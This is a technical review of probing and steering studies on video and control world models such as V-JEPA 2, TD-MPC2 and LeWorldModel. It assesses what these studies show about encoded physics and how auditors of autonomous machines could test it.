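Meta's researchers first tested the behavior of the original V-JEPA. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from psychologists, who show infants a possible and an impossible version of the same event and compare how long the infants look at each.

For a video model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. The model predicts the latent state of the next few frames and then encodes the frames that actually follow. Its "surprise" is the distance between the two:

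$$S_t = \lVert \hat z_t - z_t \rVert_1$$

The surprise $S_t$ is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the actual ones. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, $S_t$ should be larger than in a matching video where it does come out. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher surprise.

On IntPhys, a benchmark of simple computer-generated scenes, V-JEPA got 98% of the pairs right, while untrained copies got about 50%. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two benchmarks that cover more kinds of event. Garrido and colleagues also tested a smaller V-JEPA on each type of event. On GRASP videos about whether an object has enough support, it scored 98%, against 58% for untrained networks. It did not reliably beat untrained networks on collisions or on whether solid objects pass through each other. They suspect that such interactions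 are too rare in the training videos. The model also couldn't take an action as input, so it couldn't predict what an action would cause. Both limitations matter for a machine that has to avoid hitting things.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a harder benchmark with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of view. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and it either continues straight or suddenly changes course. Continuing straight is possible only without the obstacle, and changing course is possible only with it, so a model can't succeed by learning that one kind of motion is always impossible.

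| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| People | not given | 96.4% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the models' scores are inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run. The 98% therefore holds for scenes like those in IntPhys, but not much beyond them. Joseph and colleagues used the original IntPhys to study plausibility, so their results come from scenes in which the models do well.

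### Reading the encoder layer by layer

An encoder of this kind is a stack of layers (24 in V-JEPA 2 Large), each of which computes new latent numbers from the previous layer's. An auditor can attach a probe to any layer. Joseph and colleagues averaged each layer's numbers over the whole clip and trained a separate linear probe on every layer to tell possible IntPhys videos from impossible ones. The possible and impossible videos in each pair differ only at one breakpoint frame, where an object vanishes, changes shape or reverses its path.

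In the early layers, the probes were correct about 50% of the time. About a third of the way through the network, accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95%. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. All three sizes of V-JEPA 2 showed this pattern, and so did the largest VideoMAE-v2, a rival model that learns by reconstructing missing pixels. Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 showed no reliable jump.

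Joseph and colleagues call this depth the Physics Emergence Zone, a name that may be too strong. Probes also become able to tell shuffled videos from unshuffled ones at this depth, while object counting and image classification show no such jump. These layers clearly represent the order of events. But the impossible IntPhys videos contain an abrupt break, so a probe could do well by detecting any sudden change, whether or not it violates physics.

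The researchers trained a new predictor on each layer in turn and reran the surprise test, and the middle layers gave the best results. The researchers suggest that performance declines in the last layers because these are tuned to the training objective at the expense of detail about individual objects. If a vehicle's planner received only the last layer's output, it might therefore lack information that a probe had read accurately from the middle layers.

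### Speed, direction and acceleration

Plausibility is a vague quantity, so Joseph and colleagues also made videos whose physics they knew exactly. Each video shows, from directly above, a single ball rolling without friction for two-thirds of a second. One set has 392 videos, covering eight directions and seven speeds, with seven starting positions for each combination of direction and speed. In another set of 280, the ball starts at rest and a constant force accelerates it.

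The direction probes predict the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself, because 359 degrees is nearly the same direction as 1 degree. Probes could read speed and the size of the acceleration from the earliest layers, but they could read direction reliably only from one-third of the way through the model. At that depth, probes trained on one half of the picture also began to work on the other half, so reading direction no longer depended on where the ball was. An auditor could copy this half-picture test directly, and it takes little effort. It would help rule out direction probes that work only where the ball appeared in the training videos, which would be of little use on a road.

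One of the paper's claims about acceleration seems unsafe. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network doesn't need to work out velocity first, because acceleration is readable just as early. In their accelerating videos, however, every ball starts from rest and every clip has the same length. The speed at any moment is then

$$v = at$$

so a ball with twice the acceleration also has twice the speed throughout. A probe that appears to read acceleration could simply be reading average speed. To separate the two, the balls would need different starting speeds, so that a fast ball could be slowing down and a slow one speeding up. The same trap awaits an auditor who probes for braking force using only stops from 50 kilometres per hour.

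Probe scores for direction of motion can also mislead. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares how well linear probes read motion from video encoders and from SigLIP, an encoder trained to match still images with text. On direction of motion, the probes scored 98.8% with V-JEPA and 97.4% with SigLIP. SigLIP did so well because the object's position at the first time step was enough to determine its direction in those clips. The gap was wider for whether a clip runs forwards or backwards (80.8% for V-JEPA and 65.3% for SigLIP).

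The rolling-ball videos avoid this leak by varying the starting position, but some static information about direction remains. A ball moving at 4 metres per second covers about 2.5 metres during the clip, so its average position is more than a metre from its start, in the direction of travel. Because the starting positions are spread over only 4 metres each way, average position alone is a fair clue to direction. This clue could hardly produce the R-squared of 0.97 that Joseph and colleagues report, but it might explain part of the moderate scores in the early layers.

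In tests on CLEVRER, a set of videos with several moving objects, direction again emerged at about one third of the model's depth. The scores for individual objects were far lower, and the R-squared for velocity appears to stay below 0.4. A street also has several moving objects, so it is closer to CLEVRER than to a video of one ball on an empty floor.

### What an angle of 69 degrees means

Direction and plausibility become readable at the same depth, so the network might determine plausibility by tracking motion. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the parts of the latent state that the two kinds of probe use.

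A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of latent numbers (1,024 in V-JEPA 2 Large). The directions from several probes for the same quantity together span a subspace. If the subspaces for two quantities coincide, the angle between them is 0 degrees, and the probes for both read the same combinations of latent numbers. If the angle is 90 degrees, changing the latent numbers along one subspace does not change the probe readings for the other quantity.

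The average angle between the motion-direction subspace and the plausibility subspace was about 69 degrees at layer 8. That might suggest some sharing, but the comparison has to allow for chance. A random subspace with $k$ dimensions, in a space of $d$ dimensions, captures on average this share of any other direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overlap}] = \frac{k}{d}$$

At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 dimensions, so the overlap expected by chance is 136/1,024, or 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%. An overlap of 13.3% corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees, which is therefore the angle to expect between two unrelated subspaces of these sizes. In the last four layers, the direction subspace has 400 dimensions and the angle falls to about 52 degrees. Chance alone would give about 51 degrees there, so the smaller angle is little evidence of growing agreement between the subspaces.

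Auditors therefore have to test separately for direction and physical plausibility. A model that represents where a cyclist is heading may not represent that the cyclist can't pass through a parked van.

Joseph and colleagues go further and say the result rules out the reuse of motion information for plausibility. The angle doesn't establish this, because it shows only that the two probes read different numbers at one layer, not how the network computed them. In the warehouse example, a latent state could store the cart's position and speed in perpendicular directions, and the dynamics model would still use speed to compute the next position. Similarly, an early layer could use the direction of motion to detect an impossible reversal and then store the result somewhere else.

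### Blocking attention to nearby places and moments

A second experiment gives stronger evidence that one of the two readings can hold without the other. Transformers combine information from different parts of their input through an operation called attention. V-JEPA 2 divides a 16-frame clip into 8 time steps with 196 image patches each, and attention lets every patch draw on every other patch. About a third of the way through the network, some parts attend mostly to patches nearby in space and time. Joseph and colleagues blocked this local attention in those layers only and measured the effect on three tasks.

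| Attention blocked | Direction (R-squared) | Plausibility | Image classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The blocking hardly changed image classification, which needs no motion, so it did not simply damage the whole network. More severe blocking did, and cut classification accuracy to 11.2%. Joseph and colleagues conclude that direction and plausibility depend on the same local processing, and the table supports them in the sense that performance on both fell.

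Plausibility and direction scored worst in different settings. Blocking three time steps reduced plausibility to chance, while direction still scored 0.83. An auditor who probed only for direction, with a pass mark of 0.8, would have approved that damaged network. The combined setting nearly erased direction but left plausibility above chance. These figures show that such a split is possible, but they can't show how often it happens in an ordinary model because the damage was artificial.

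### Steering the encoded direction

Joseph and colleagues then tried an activation intervention on the encoded direction of motion. Before they could do this, they had to find out how many dimensions carried the information:

1. Train a linear probe for direction.
2. Remove from the latent numbers everything that lies along the probe's weights.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat until new probes do little better than chance.

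The second probe also succeeded, which shows that the network spreads direction of motion across many features. Direction needed roughly 40 to 50 separate features a third of the way through the network and up to 80 near the output, while plausibility needed about 20. Many individual units respond most strongly to one direction and less to directions further from it, and their preferred directions together cover the full circle.

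This redundancy defeats simple editing. When the researchers changed the latent numbers along one probe's weights, the decoded direction remained more than 80 degrees from the target on average, about where it had been without any edit. When they used all the probes, the error fell below 0.5 degrees. The edit works as follows:

$$x^* = Vc^* + x_\perp$$

The columns of $V$ span the direction subspace, and $x_\perp$ is the part of the latent state outside it, which does not change. The vector $c^*$ contains the new coordinates within the subspace, chosen so that all the probes output the target angle.

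The 0.5 degrees is less impressive than it looks, because that last step solves for numbers that give the probes the desired reading. A better test, in the paper's appendix, scores the edits with a separate probe trained on different videos. Without steering, this probe's readings were 82.9 degrees from the target on average. The error stayed above 50 degrees with edits based on one to five probes and fell to 11.9 with edits based on 20. An auditor should quote the 11.9, which compares well with the separate probe's error of 4.9 degrees on unedited videos.

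Even that figure measures only what a probe reads after the edit. In the Othello experiment, editing the encoded board changed which moves the network predicted. In the V-JEPA 2 experiment, nobody checked whether editing the direction changed a physical decision or forecast. V-JEPA 2 comes with a predictor, so one could pass it the edited numbers and see whether the predicted ball moves in the new direction. Without that test, the experiment shows that direction can be rewritten throughout much of the latent state, but not that anything downstream depends on it.

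*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) has a more serious form of the same weakness. Alam took a plausibility probe from layer 5 of a small 12-layer VideoMAE and added a multiple of its weights to the network's activations. The same probe then classified every video as impossible, or as possible if the multiple was negative. This result follows from the arithmetic. The probe's score is $w \cdot f + b$, where $f$ is the averaged activations, so adding $\alpha w / \lVert w \rVert$ to $f$ raises the score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ whatever the video contains.

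Alam also reports that edits at layers 6 to 11 had no effect, and takes this as evidence that the network represents physics at layer 5 or earlier. But the score comes from layer 5, which edits at later layers can't affect. The probe was also weak. Its accuracy was 70.1% at layer 5 and 69.8% at layer 0, the first layer, so most of what it detected was available before the network had done much processing.

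### Steering that changes the video

Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine forces, contact between objects or long interactions, and they warn that a single synthetic ball may not represent natural video. They also left out diffusion models, which generate video by gradually removing noise and might organise physical information differently.

In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) probed three large video diffusion models (Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0) using simulated balls that roll, collide or fly through the air. To find out what the networks had added, they fitted the same kind of probe to the models' input. Probes on single time steps of the clean input predicted the strength of gravity poorly (R-squared of 0.07 to 0.12), while probes on the activations for the same steps reached 0.41 to 0.81.

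To test steering, they chose cases in which the ball would have rolled left, pushed the activations towards "right" during the early part of generation, and counted how often the ball rolled right in the finished video. As a control, they pushed towards "left" with the same method, and no balls rolled right. Asking in the text prompt for a ball that rolls right worked in 30% of cases for Wan and under 5% for the other two generators. Steering with the probe's direction worked more often than prompting in all three. The V-JEPA 2 experiment lacks this kind of evidence, but the steering test covers only left and right, and the team could not find a usable way to steer other quantities.

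An audit that relied only on probe scores in familiar scenes would have rated Open-Sora and the other two generators almost equally. With little noise in the input, Open-Sora's probe scores matched theirs on five of six quantities. But when Kneifl and colleagues changed the background, the camera angle, or the shape or number of objects, its typical R-squared fell from 0.84 to 0.30, even after they rescaled the probe's output using ten videos of the new scene. Wan's fell only from 0.98 to 0.88. Steering also worked least well on Open-Sora.

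### A stronger probe on the same videos

In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam used three kinds of probe to compare V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the diffusion model LTX-Video. The strongest probe, a small attention network, reads the latent numbers for every place and moment without averaging them first.

One of their tests used pairs of videos from the benchmark Minimal Video Pairs, in which the two videos look alike but have opposite answers. The pairs they kept all come from InfLevel, GRASP and IntPhys, the three benchmarks that Garrido and colleagues used, and over half are from InfLevel. V-JEPA's own surprise had scored 62% on InfLevel. The attention probe got both videos right in 95% of pairs.

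One explanation for the gap is that the encoder holds information about plausibility that its predictions barely reflect. Another is that the probe learned patterns in the benchmarks from nearly 3,000 labelled training pairs. Punzo and colleagues tested for memorisation by retraining the probe with random labels, and its score fell to about 10%. That control doesn't rule out a shortcut that works in both the training and the test videos, such as a visual quirk that the simulator leaves in impossible scenes. The two explanations have very different consequences for safety, and only a test of the model's own predictions or decisions can distinguish them.

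Shuffling the frames also helps show whether a probe's score depends on the order of events. On the Minimal Video Pairs, shuffling lowered V-JEPA 2's score with the attention probe by about 30 points, so order mattered. On IntPhys 2, it did not change the newer V-JEPA 2.1's scores at all with two of the three probes. Those scores therefore did not depend on order, which is odd for a test of physics.

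### Which layer, how many dimensions, which controls

These studies don't support a fixed rule about how deep in a model to look for physical information. Joseph and colleagues got their best plausibility readings from the middle of V-JEPA 2. Punzo and colleagues, who sampled four depths, also got weak results a quarter of the way through, but their best results for the same model often came from the last layer. In the generators that Kneifl and colleagues tested, physical quantities were readable from the first few layers onwards. Kneifl and colleagues also cite a study by Esmati and colleagues, which found that the layers where information is easiest to read are not the ones where it most affects the output.

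An auditor should probe every layer, choose the best one using one set of videos, and report its score on another set. The auditor should also report the score at the layer that feeds the predictor or planner, because that layer holds the information the machine can act on. Averaging over the whole picture can also hide a problem. Kneifl and colleagues got better readings from the 1% to 2% of the latent numbers around the object than from the whole clip, and their whole-clip probes failed almost completely when the background changed.

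The auditor has to determine how many dimensions to edit from the model under test. For layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large, the steering experiment used 25 probes with two outputs each, or 50 dimensions, while the subspace comparison arrived at 136 with a different set of probes, so neither number is a fixed property of the network. It makes more sense to add dimensions until the output of a separate probe, trained on other videos, changes to match the edit, and to publish the whole curve. Failure to steer with a single direction proves very little. The auditor should also edit an equal number of random dimensions by the same amount, since any large enough edit might change the output, regardless of which dimensions it alters.

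Different controls catch different mistakes:

| Control | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Untrained copy of the network | Information that was already in the video |
| Random labels | A probe that memorises |
| Single frames and shuffled frames | Cues that need no motion, or no order of events |
| Test videos that vary speed and acceleration independently | A probe that reads a related quantity |
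| New backgrounds, viewpoints and objects | A probe tied to its training scenes |
| Random subspaces of the same size | Overlap that is due to chance |
| Steering in the opposite direction | Output that changes under any disturbance |

All of these measurements could be made on V-JEPA 2 today, but the decisive one for a licence would test whether changing an encoded quantity changes the planner's decision. Suppose a car's camera shows a pedestrian walking towards the road. The auditor leaves the images unchanged, edits the encoded direction so that it represents the pedestrian walking away, and checks whether the planner stops preparing to brake. The reverse edit should make the planner brake for a pedestrian who is walking away. If neither edit changes the plan, the planner is probably relying on something other than the encoded direction, even if a probe can read that direction accurately.

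## Testing internal dynamics in three control models

The V-JEPA 2 experiments examined an encoder, but a machine that plans also depends on a dynamics model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested encoders and dynamics together in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel (LeWM), on simulated machines simple enough to check every prediction against the truth. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 often controlled these machines well even though their rollouts were badly wrong.

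### Two conditions for a faithful model

Let $s$ be the true state of a machine and $f(s,a)$ the state that follows when it takes action $a$. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the sensors and encoder produce when the machine is in state $s$. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it meets two conditions:

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

$$r(s) = r(s') \;\Rightarrow\; s = s'$$

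The first condition requires two ways of getting the next latent state to give the same result. For the warehouse cart, one way is to encode the present situation and let the dynamics model predict the next latent state. The other is to let the real cart move and then encode the resulting situation.

The second condition requires different physical states to have different latent states. If a loaded cart and an empty one had the same latent state, the model couldn't predict that the loaded one takes longer to stop.

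This definition requires the model to keep the entire state so that one model can serve any task. That is more than licensing requires. A car's model can safely omit the colour of the car behind it, so an auditor would apply the second condition only to the quantities that matter in the operating domain.

### Latent rollout consistency

Nobody can check the first condition for every state and action, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measure how closely a model meets it on recorded episodes. They give the model the start of an episode and then only the recorded actions. The model rolls out $H$ steps without any new observations. They then encode what really happened up to step $H$ and compare the two latent states. Their score, latent rollout consistency (LRC), is an R-squared over all episodes $e$ and all the latent numbers together:

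$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \hat z_{e,H} \rVert^2}{\sum_e \lVert z_{e,H} - \bar z_H \rVert^2}$$

Here $z_{e,H}$ is the encoding of what happened, $\hat z_{e,H}$ is the prediction, and $\bar z_H$ is the average encoding across episodes. A perfect prediction scores 100%, and, as with any R-squared, a bad one can score below 0.

Suppose the cart's latent state consists of just its position and speed, and an auditor has three recorded runs:

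| Run | Encoded position | Predicted position | Encoded speed | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The squared errors add up to 0.02 for position and 0.08 for speed. The squared deviations from the average add up to 2.00 for position and 0.02 for speed. LRC is therefore 1 − 0.10/2.02, or about 95%.

That total score looks good, but the model has the speeds backwards. On speed alone, the score would be 1 − 0.08/0.02, or −300%. The speed errors have little effect on the total because position varies far more than speed in these units. An auditor should therefore also decode the predicted latent states into physical quantities and score each one separately.

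### How a collapsed model can score well

LRC compares a model's predictions with the same model's encodings, so an encoder that discards information can make the test easier.

LeWM learns by reducing the distance between the latent state it predicts and the one it encodes from the next frame. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) explain in *LeWorldModel* that this goal alone leads to collapse, because the encoder can reduce the prediction error to zero by turning every image into the same vector. They prevent this with a second training term, which projects the latent vectors onto 1,024 random directions and penalises the model if the values along them don't follow a bell curve.

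Complete collapse is easy to detect because the encodings no longer vary and the denominator of LRC is zero. Partial collapse is harder to detect. Suppose the encoder kept only the colour of the warehouse floor, which differs between recordings but never changes during one. The model could predict the colour perfectly and would score 100%, but its latent state would contain nothing about the cart.

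Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore combine LRC with probes that read the physical state. *world2vec* (2026), which proposes a smaller control model, also measures representation quality separately from rollout quality.

### Breaking one part of a perfect simulator

The earlier example of a cart and pole with noisy dynamics comes from a larger experiment on the CartPole swing-up task, which tested what each score can detect. The experiment used a copy of the true simulator in place of a learned model, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider could add noise to one part and leave everything else exact. The planner tried 50 random action sequences in this copy, executed the first action of the best one, and then planned again.

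In that example, LRC fell along with reward, but the probes necessarily stayed perfect because a probe reads the state at one moment and the noise acts between moments. The example proves that this failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in trained models.

The researchers next applied a reversible nonlinear transformation to the state and added the same noise. Even before they added noise, a linear probe did poorly, although the planner still worked well. A nonlinear probe stayed perfect throughout, while reward again tracked LRC.

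When they left the dynamics exact and added noise to the encoder, LRC collapsed but reward could stay high. The planner observed the cart again before every action, so an encoding error had little time to grow. Over a long rollout, the same error grew until the prediction was useless. A low LRC is therefore a reason to check how far ahead the machine plans before concluding that it is unsafe.

### High rewards with poor rollouts

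For the main experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained the three models to control a pendulum, CartPole and Reacher (a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target). They trained one version of each model on the true physical state and another on camera images, with four repetitions of each. They then measured LRC on 1,000 episodes per machine, in which random actions produced a wide range of motion.

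DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from the task's reward. LeWM learns only to predict, and a separate planner uses it afterwards.

The table shows five of the CartPole results. The last two models received one camera frame plus the true velocities whenever they encoded an observation, but no velocities during a rollout. Reward is the total over an episode, and the paper highlights totals above 700.

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
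|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one frame and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, one frame and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

Thirty steps cover 0.6 seconds at the paper's stated step of 0.02 seconds, although one passage gives the total as 0.3 seconds. Thirty steps ahead, TD-MPC2 given one frame predicted hardly better than a constant average, yet it controlled the cart almost as well as the version given the true state. LeWM given the same input predicted far better but failed at the task.

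Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training for reward lets a model rely on shortcuts that suit the task, or lets the networks that choose actions make up for errors in the dynamics. Another, simpler reason may be that neither DreamerV3 nor TD-MPC2 needs an accurate prediction for step 30. DreamerV3's trained controller acts on the current latent state without a rollout, and TD-MPC2 usually predicts only a few steps ahead before it observes again.

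LeWM does need one, because its planner relies on nothing else and swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps. An LRC of 94.4% leaves dozens of times more error than an LRC of 99.9%.

The planner might still be responsible for part of LeWM's failure. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that a planner can make this kind of model look worse than it is, because it scores each plan by the predicted state at the last step but replans before reaching that step. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider mostly avoided this problem by adding up the distance from the goal over the whole plan. They also measured that distance in decoded physical quantities, which earned more reward than measuring it between latent states.

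The abstract's claim that none of the models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully nonetheless goes too far. LeWM with the true state scored 99.9% at 30 steps and earned 757, so it looks like an exception, at least on CartPole. The claim fits the camera versions much better, and those are closer to what a car or robot would use.

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also argues against training and choosing models on the assumption that better prediction means better control. A regulator who accepted LRC in place of driving tests would make the same mistake, since LRC ranks LeWM with one frame far above TD-MPC2 in the table.

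### Positions survive, velocities fade

Rollouts from models trained on camera images lost accuracy faster than rollouts from models given the true state, and became almost as inaccurate as a forecast in which nothing moves. To find out why, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained nonlinear probes to read each physical quantity from the latent states. They express a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. If the control probe is off by 1 metre per second on average, an error of 10% means the probe is off by 0.1 metres per second.

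Position errors were between 0 and 7% in most conditions. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22%, and models trained on images did much worse than models trained on the true state. Prediction errors also grew with speed, which is a problem in a vehicle because errors at high speed do the most harm.

As a remedy, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the CartPole models with the true velocities added to the input. They also trained versions that received one frame at a time instead of three.

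| Input | TD-MPC2, LRC at 10 steps | TD-MPC2, velocity error | LeWM, LRC at 10 steps | LeWM, velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frames | 29.6% | 11.5% | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| Three frames and velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| One frame | 27.7% | 130.6% | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| One frame and velocities | 79.5% | 1.8% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

Giving the models velocities helped TD-MPC2 and LeWM greatly, so the lack of accurate velocities caused part of the problem. It did not help DreamerV3, perhaps because the velocities went only to its encoder and not to its dynamics model. It also did not reliably improve control. TD-MPC2's reward changed little, DreamerV3's fell, and LeWM's stayed below 200.

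LeWM with one frame scored 79.4% on LRC even though its latent state contained no readable velocity. Ten steps take only 0.2 seconds, and a cart doesn't move far in that time, so a model can do fairly well by predicting positions close to the present ones. An auditor should always compare a model's LRC with the score of a forecast in which nothing moves.

With three frames, a probe could read velocity from TD-MPC2 with an error of 11.5%, yet the model's rollouts were barely better than those of the version that had lost velocity altogether. Either its dynamics model needed more accurate velocities, or it made little use of the ones it had.

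LeWM's reading of 10.2% may make the model look better than it is. Because LeWM encodes each frame separately, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave its probe three consecutive latent states, and a probe can calculate speed from three positions by itself.

### Why prediction can leave physics out

LeWM is trained to predict the next frame's latent state. Velocity has little effect on the next frame, so the model gains little by encoding it accurately. Tan and colleagues, who ran the robot-finger experiment with identical-looking objects, tested this by changing how far ahead their models had to predict. A linear probe read the object's velocity with an R-squared of 0.30 when a vision-only model predicted one step ahead, and 0.64 when it also had to predict 4 and 16 steps ahead.

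With a stronger version of LeWM's anti-collapse term, the one-step model hardly encoded even position (0.05), while the model with longer predictions reached 0.90. Preventing collapse therefore doesn't guarantee that a model encodes the physical state.

What a model was trained to predict mattered even more. In the same environment, an object's stiffness strongly affects the force on the finger but hardly changes how the object moves. Tan and colleagues gave one model the finger's touch sensor as an input and trained it to predict only its own future latent states. A probe could not read stiffness from this model (R-squared of −0.01). The probe reached 0.43 on a model that predicted touch without receiving it, and 0.50 on a model that both received and predicted touch. For comparison, a network trained to estimate stiffness directly from the sensor readings reached 0.78.

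The training goal explains this. A model trained on squared error does best by predicting the average outcome given the information it has, so tracking a quantity improves its score only if that quantity shifts the average. A model that predicts its own future latent states can even make its task easier by leaving touch out of those states.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings of a real robot arm. A probe could read the current force from an untrained network with an R-squared of 0.91, because random weights pass much of the sensor signal through. The R-squared was −0.16 after training without force as a prediction target and 0.88 after training with it.

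A developer could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that a car's world model receives data from a wheel-slip sensor, even if training has removed almost every readable trace of that data from the model. The auditor should ask which sensors feed the model and also what it had to predict in training.

As the earlier drag example showed, adding a training target for a quantity doesn't ensure that the model uses it correctly. When Tan and colleagues added targets related to mass, the probe's R-squared rose from 0.10 to 0.48. But the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only about a quarter as strongly as in the simulator, and the error in that prediction did not fall. A new output network trained directly on the difference that a push makes did reduce the error, from 0.34 to 0.19, where 1 is the error from predicting no effect.

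### The same information in harder coordinates

Images are difficult partly because they lack velocities and partly because they present positions in an awkward form. To isolate the second difficulty, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with the five numbers of CartPole's true state, velocities included, and scrambled them with a fixed network of up to three layers. The scrambling was reversible, so a perfect encoder could have undone it.

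LeWM's reward and LRC fell together as the number of layers increased, and its planner solved the task only with one layer or none. The position error was about 0.5% with one layer and above 1.5% with two. The ordinary camera version also failed, with an error slightly above 1%.

These errors are all small enough that every version would have passed a generic 5% error limit. The acceptable error depends on the task and on how quickly mistakes grow, so a regulator can't reuse a limit set for another machine. The precise figures are somewhat uncertain because the experiment used one fixed set of scrambling layers.

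### Has the model learned dynamics or remembered examples?

A model can produce accurate rollouts from memory. If it has seen thousands of pendulum swings, it could predict a new one by repeating what happened in the most similar one. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a "memoriser" that works this way and used it as the standard to beat. It finds the stored observation nearest to the present one, returns what followed it, and repeats the process from there.

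They trained 35 TD-MPC2 models on a simulated pendulum, five in each of seven conditions. One condition was a baseline, and the others changed the rollout length used in training, the size of the latent state or the amount of noise added to the data. A fixed random network turned the pendulum's state into 32 numbers, so the models again had to learn from disguised observations.

To score a predicted path, Francisco and colleagues used the Fréchet distance. They explain it with a man and a dog who walk along two curves, each at his own pace but never backwards. The distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Their skill score compares this distance with how far the pendulum really moved:

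$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{total Fréchet distance between predicted and true paths}}{\text{total of the largest true displacements}}$$

A perfect path scores 1, and a forecast in which the pendulum stays still scores 0.

At 10 steps, the baseline models averaged 0.58 and the memoriser 0.28. The trained models scored higher on average than the memoriser in all seven conditions, and the difference was statistically significant in six. At 5 steps, it was significant in only two, because copying a similar example works well over so short a time.

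At 25 steps, the trained models' advantage over a forecast in which nothing moves was not significant in any condition. Their averages were still higher than the memoriser's in every condition, as the memoriser had fallen well below 0.

The good result at 10 steps also needs qualifying. Francisco and colleagues scored the true simulator after deliberately changing its gravity, friction and motor strength. With the largest changes, which could multiply or divide the gravity coefficient by as much as 2.7, it scored 0.59, about the same as the trained baseline. They rightly warn that equal scores don't mean equal knowledge of the dynamics. Still, a model can score better than memorisation even if its physics is very poor.

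The Fréchet distance also ignores timing errors, so a predicted pendulum that follows the right path too slowly gets the same score as one that follows it at the right speed. A model that correctly predicts where a vehicle will stop, but not when, could fail to predict a collision, so an audit would need a measure that compares predicted and actual positions at the same moment.

### Responses worse than none

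The last part of the pendulum study used an activation intervention. Francisco and colleagues changed part of the latent state so that it matched a different pendulum state, let the model roll forward, and compared the change in its prediction with the change in the simulator:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\lVert \text{predicted change} - \text{true change} \rVert}{\lVert \text{true change} \rVert}$$

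(The paper's version adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a nudge should carry the pendulum 10 degrees further. A model that predicts no change has an error of 1. A model that predicts 26 degrees further, or 6 degrees in the wrong direction, has an error of 1.6.

The average errors for the seven conditions ranged from 0.84 to 1.05 at 5 steps, from 1.29 to 1.61 at 10 steps, and from 1.73 to 2.27 at 25 steps. So at 10 steps, where most conditions had passed the memorisation test, all seven did worse on average in response to an edit than a model that ignored it.

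The test was hard. The edits used states with higher speeds than the training data contained, so the errors may partly reflect extrapolation. A linear map translated the latent states into observations, and it would misrepresent dynamics that the model encodes nonlinearly. The edits also covered only one selected part of the latent state, and Francisco and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant dynamics may lie outside it.

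This short preprint covers one type of model on one pendulum, with five training runs per condition, so it gives little basis for judging TD-MPC2 in general. Its design is more useful than its results, because a memoriser is easy to build and an auditor could run one on a developer's own driving logs.

Such a failure would fit the argument in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) that world models tend to continue observed motion instead of working out the forces behind it, much as the Kepler-like orbit network did. Such a model could follow an undisturbed swing for a while and still mispredict the effect of a nudge. Neither control study tested this explanation directly.

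### From pendulums to licensed machines

CartPole is far simpler than a car in traffic, with only five state variables and one motor. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider chose such simple systems deliberately and present their results as counterexamples to the belief that successful control implies an accurate model. One clear counterexample is enough to disprove that belief, even if it comes from a simple system, so a regulator can reasonably refuse to treat a good driving record as proof that a car's world model is accurate.

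The regulator can't use these experiments to estimate how likely a given car's model is to fail. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider argue that a model which can't learn a pendulum's dynamics is unlikely to do better on something harder. That is plausible for the same model and training method, but commercial systems are far larger and learn from much more varied data. Tan and colleagues, whose models had about five million parameters, acknowledge that larger ones may represent physical quantities better by default.

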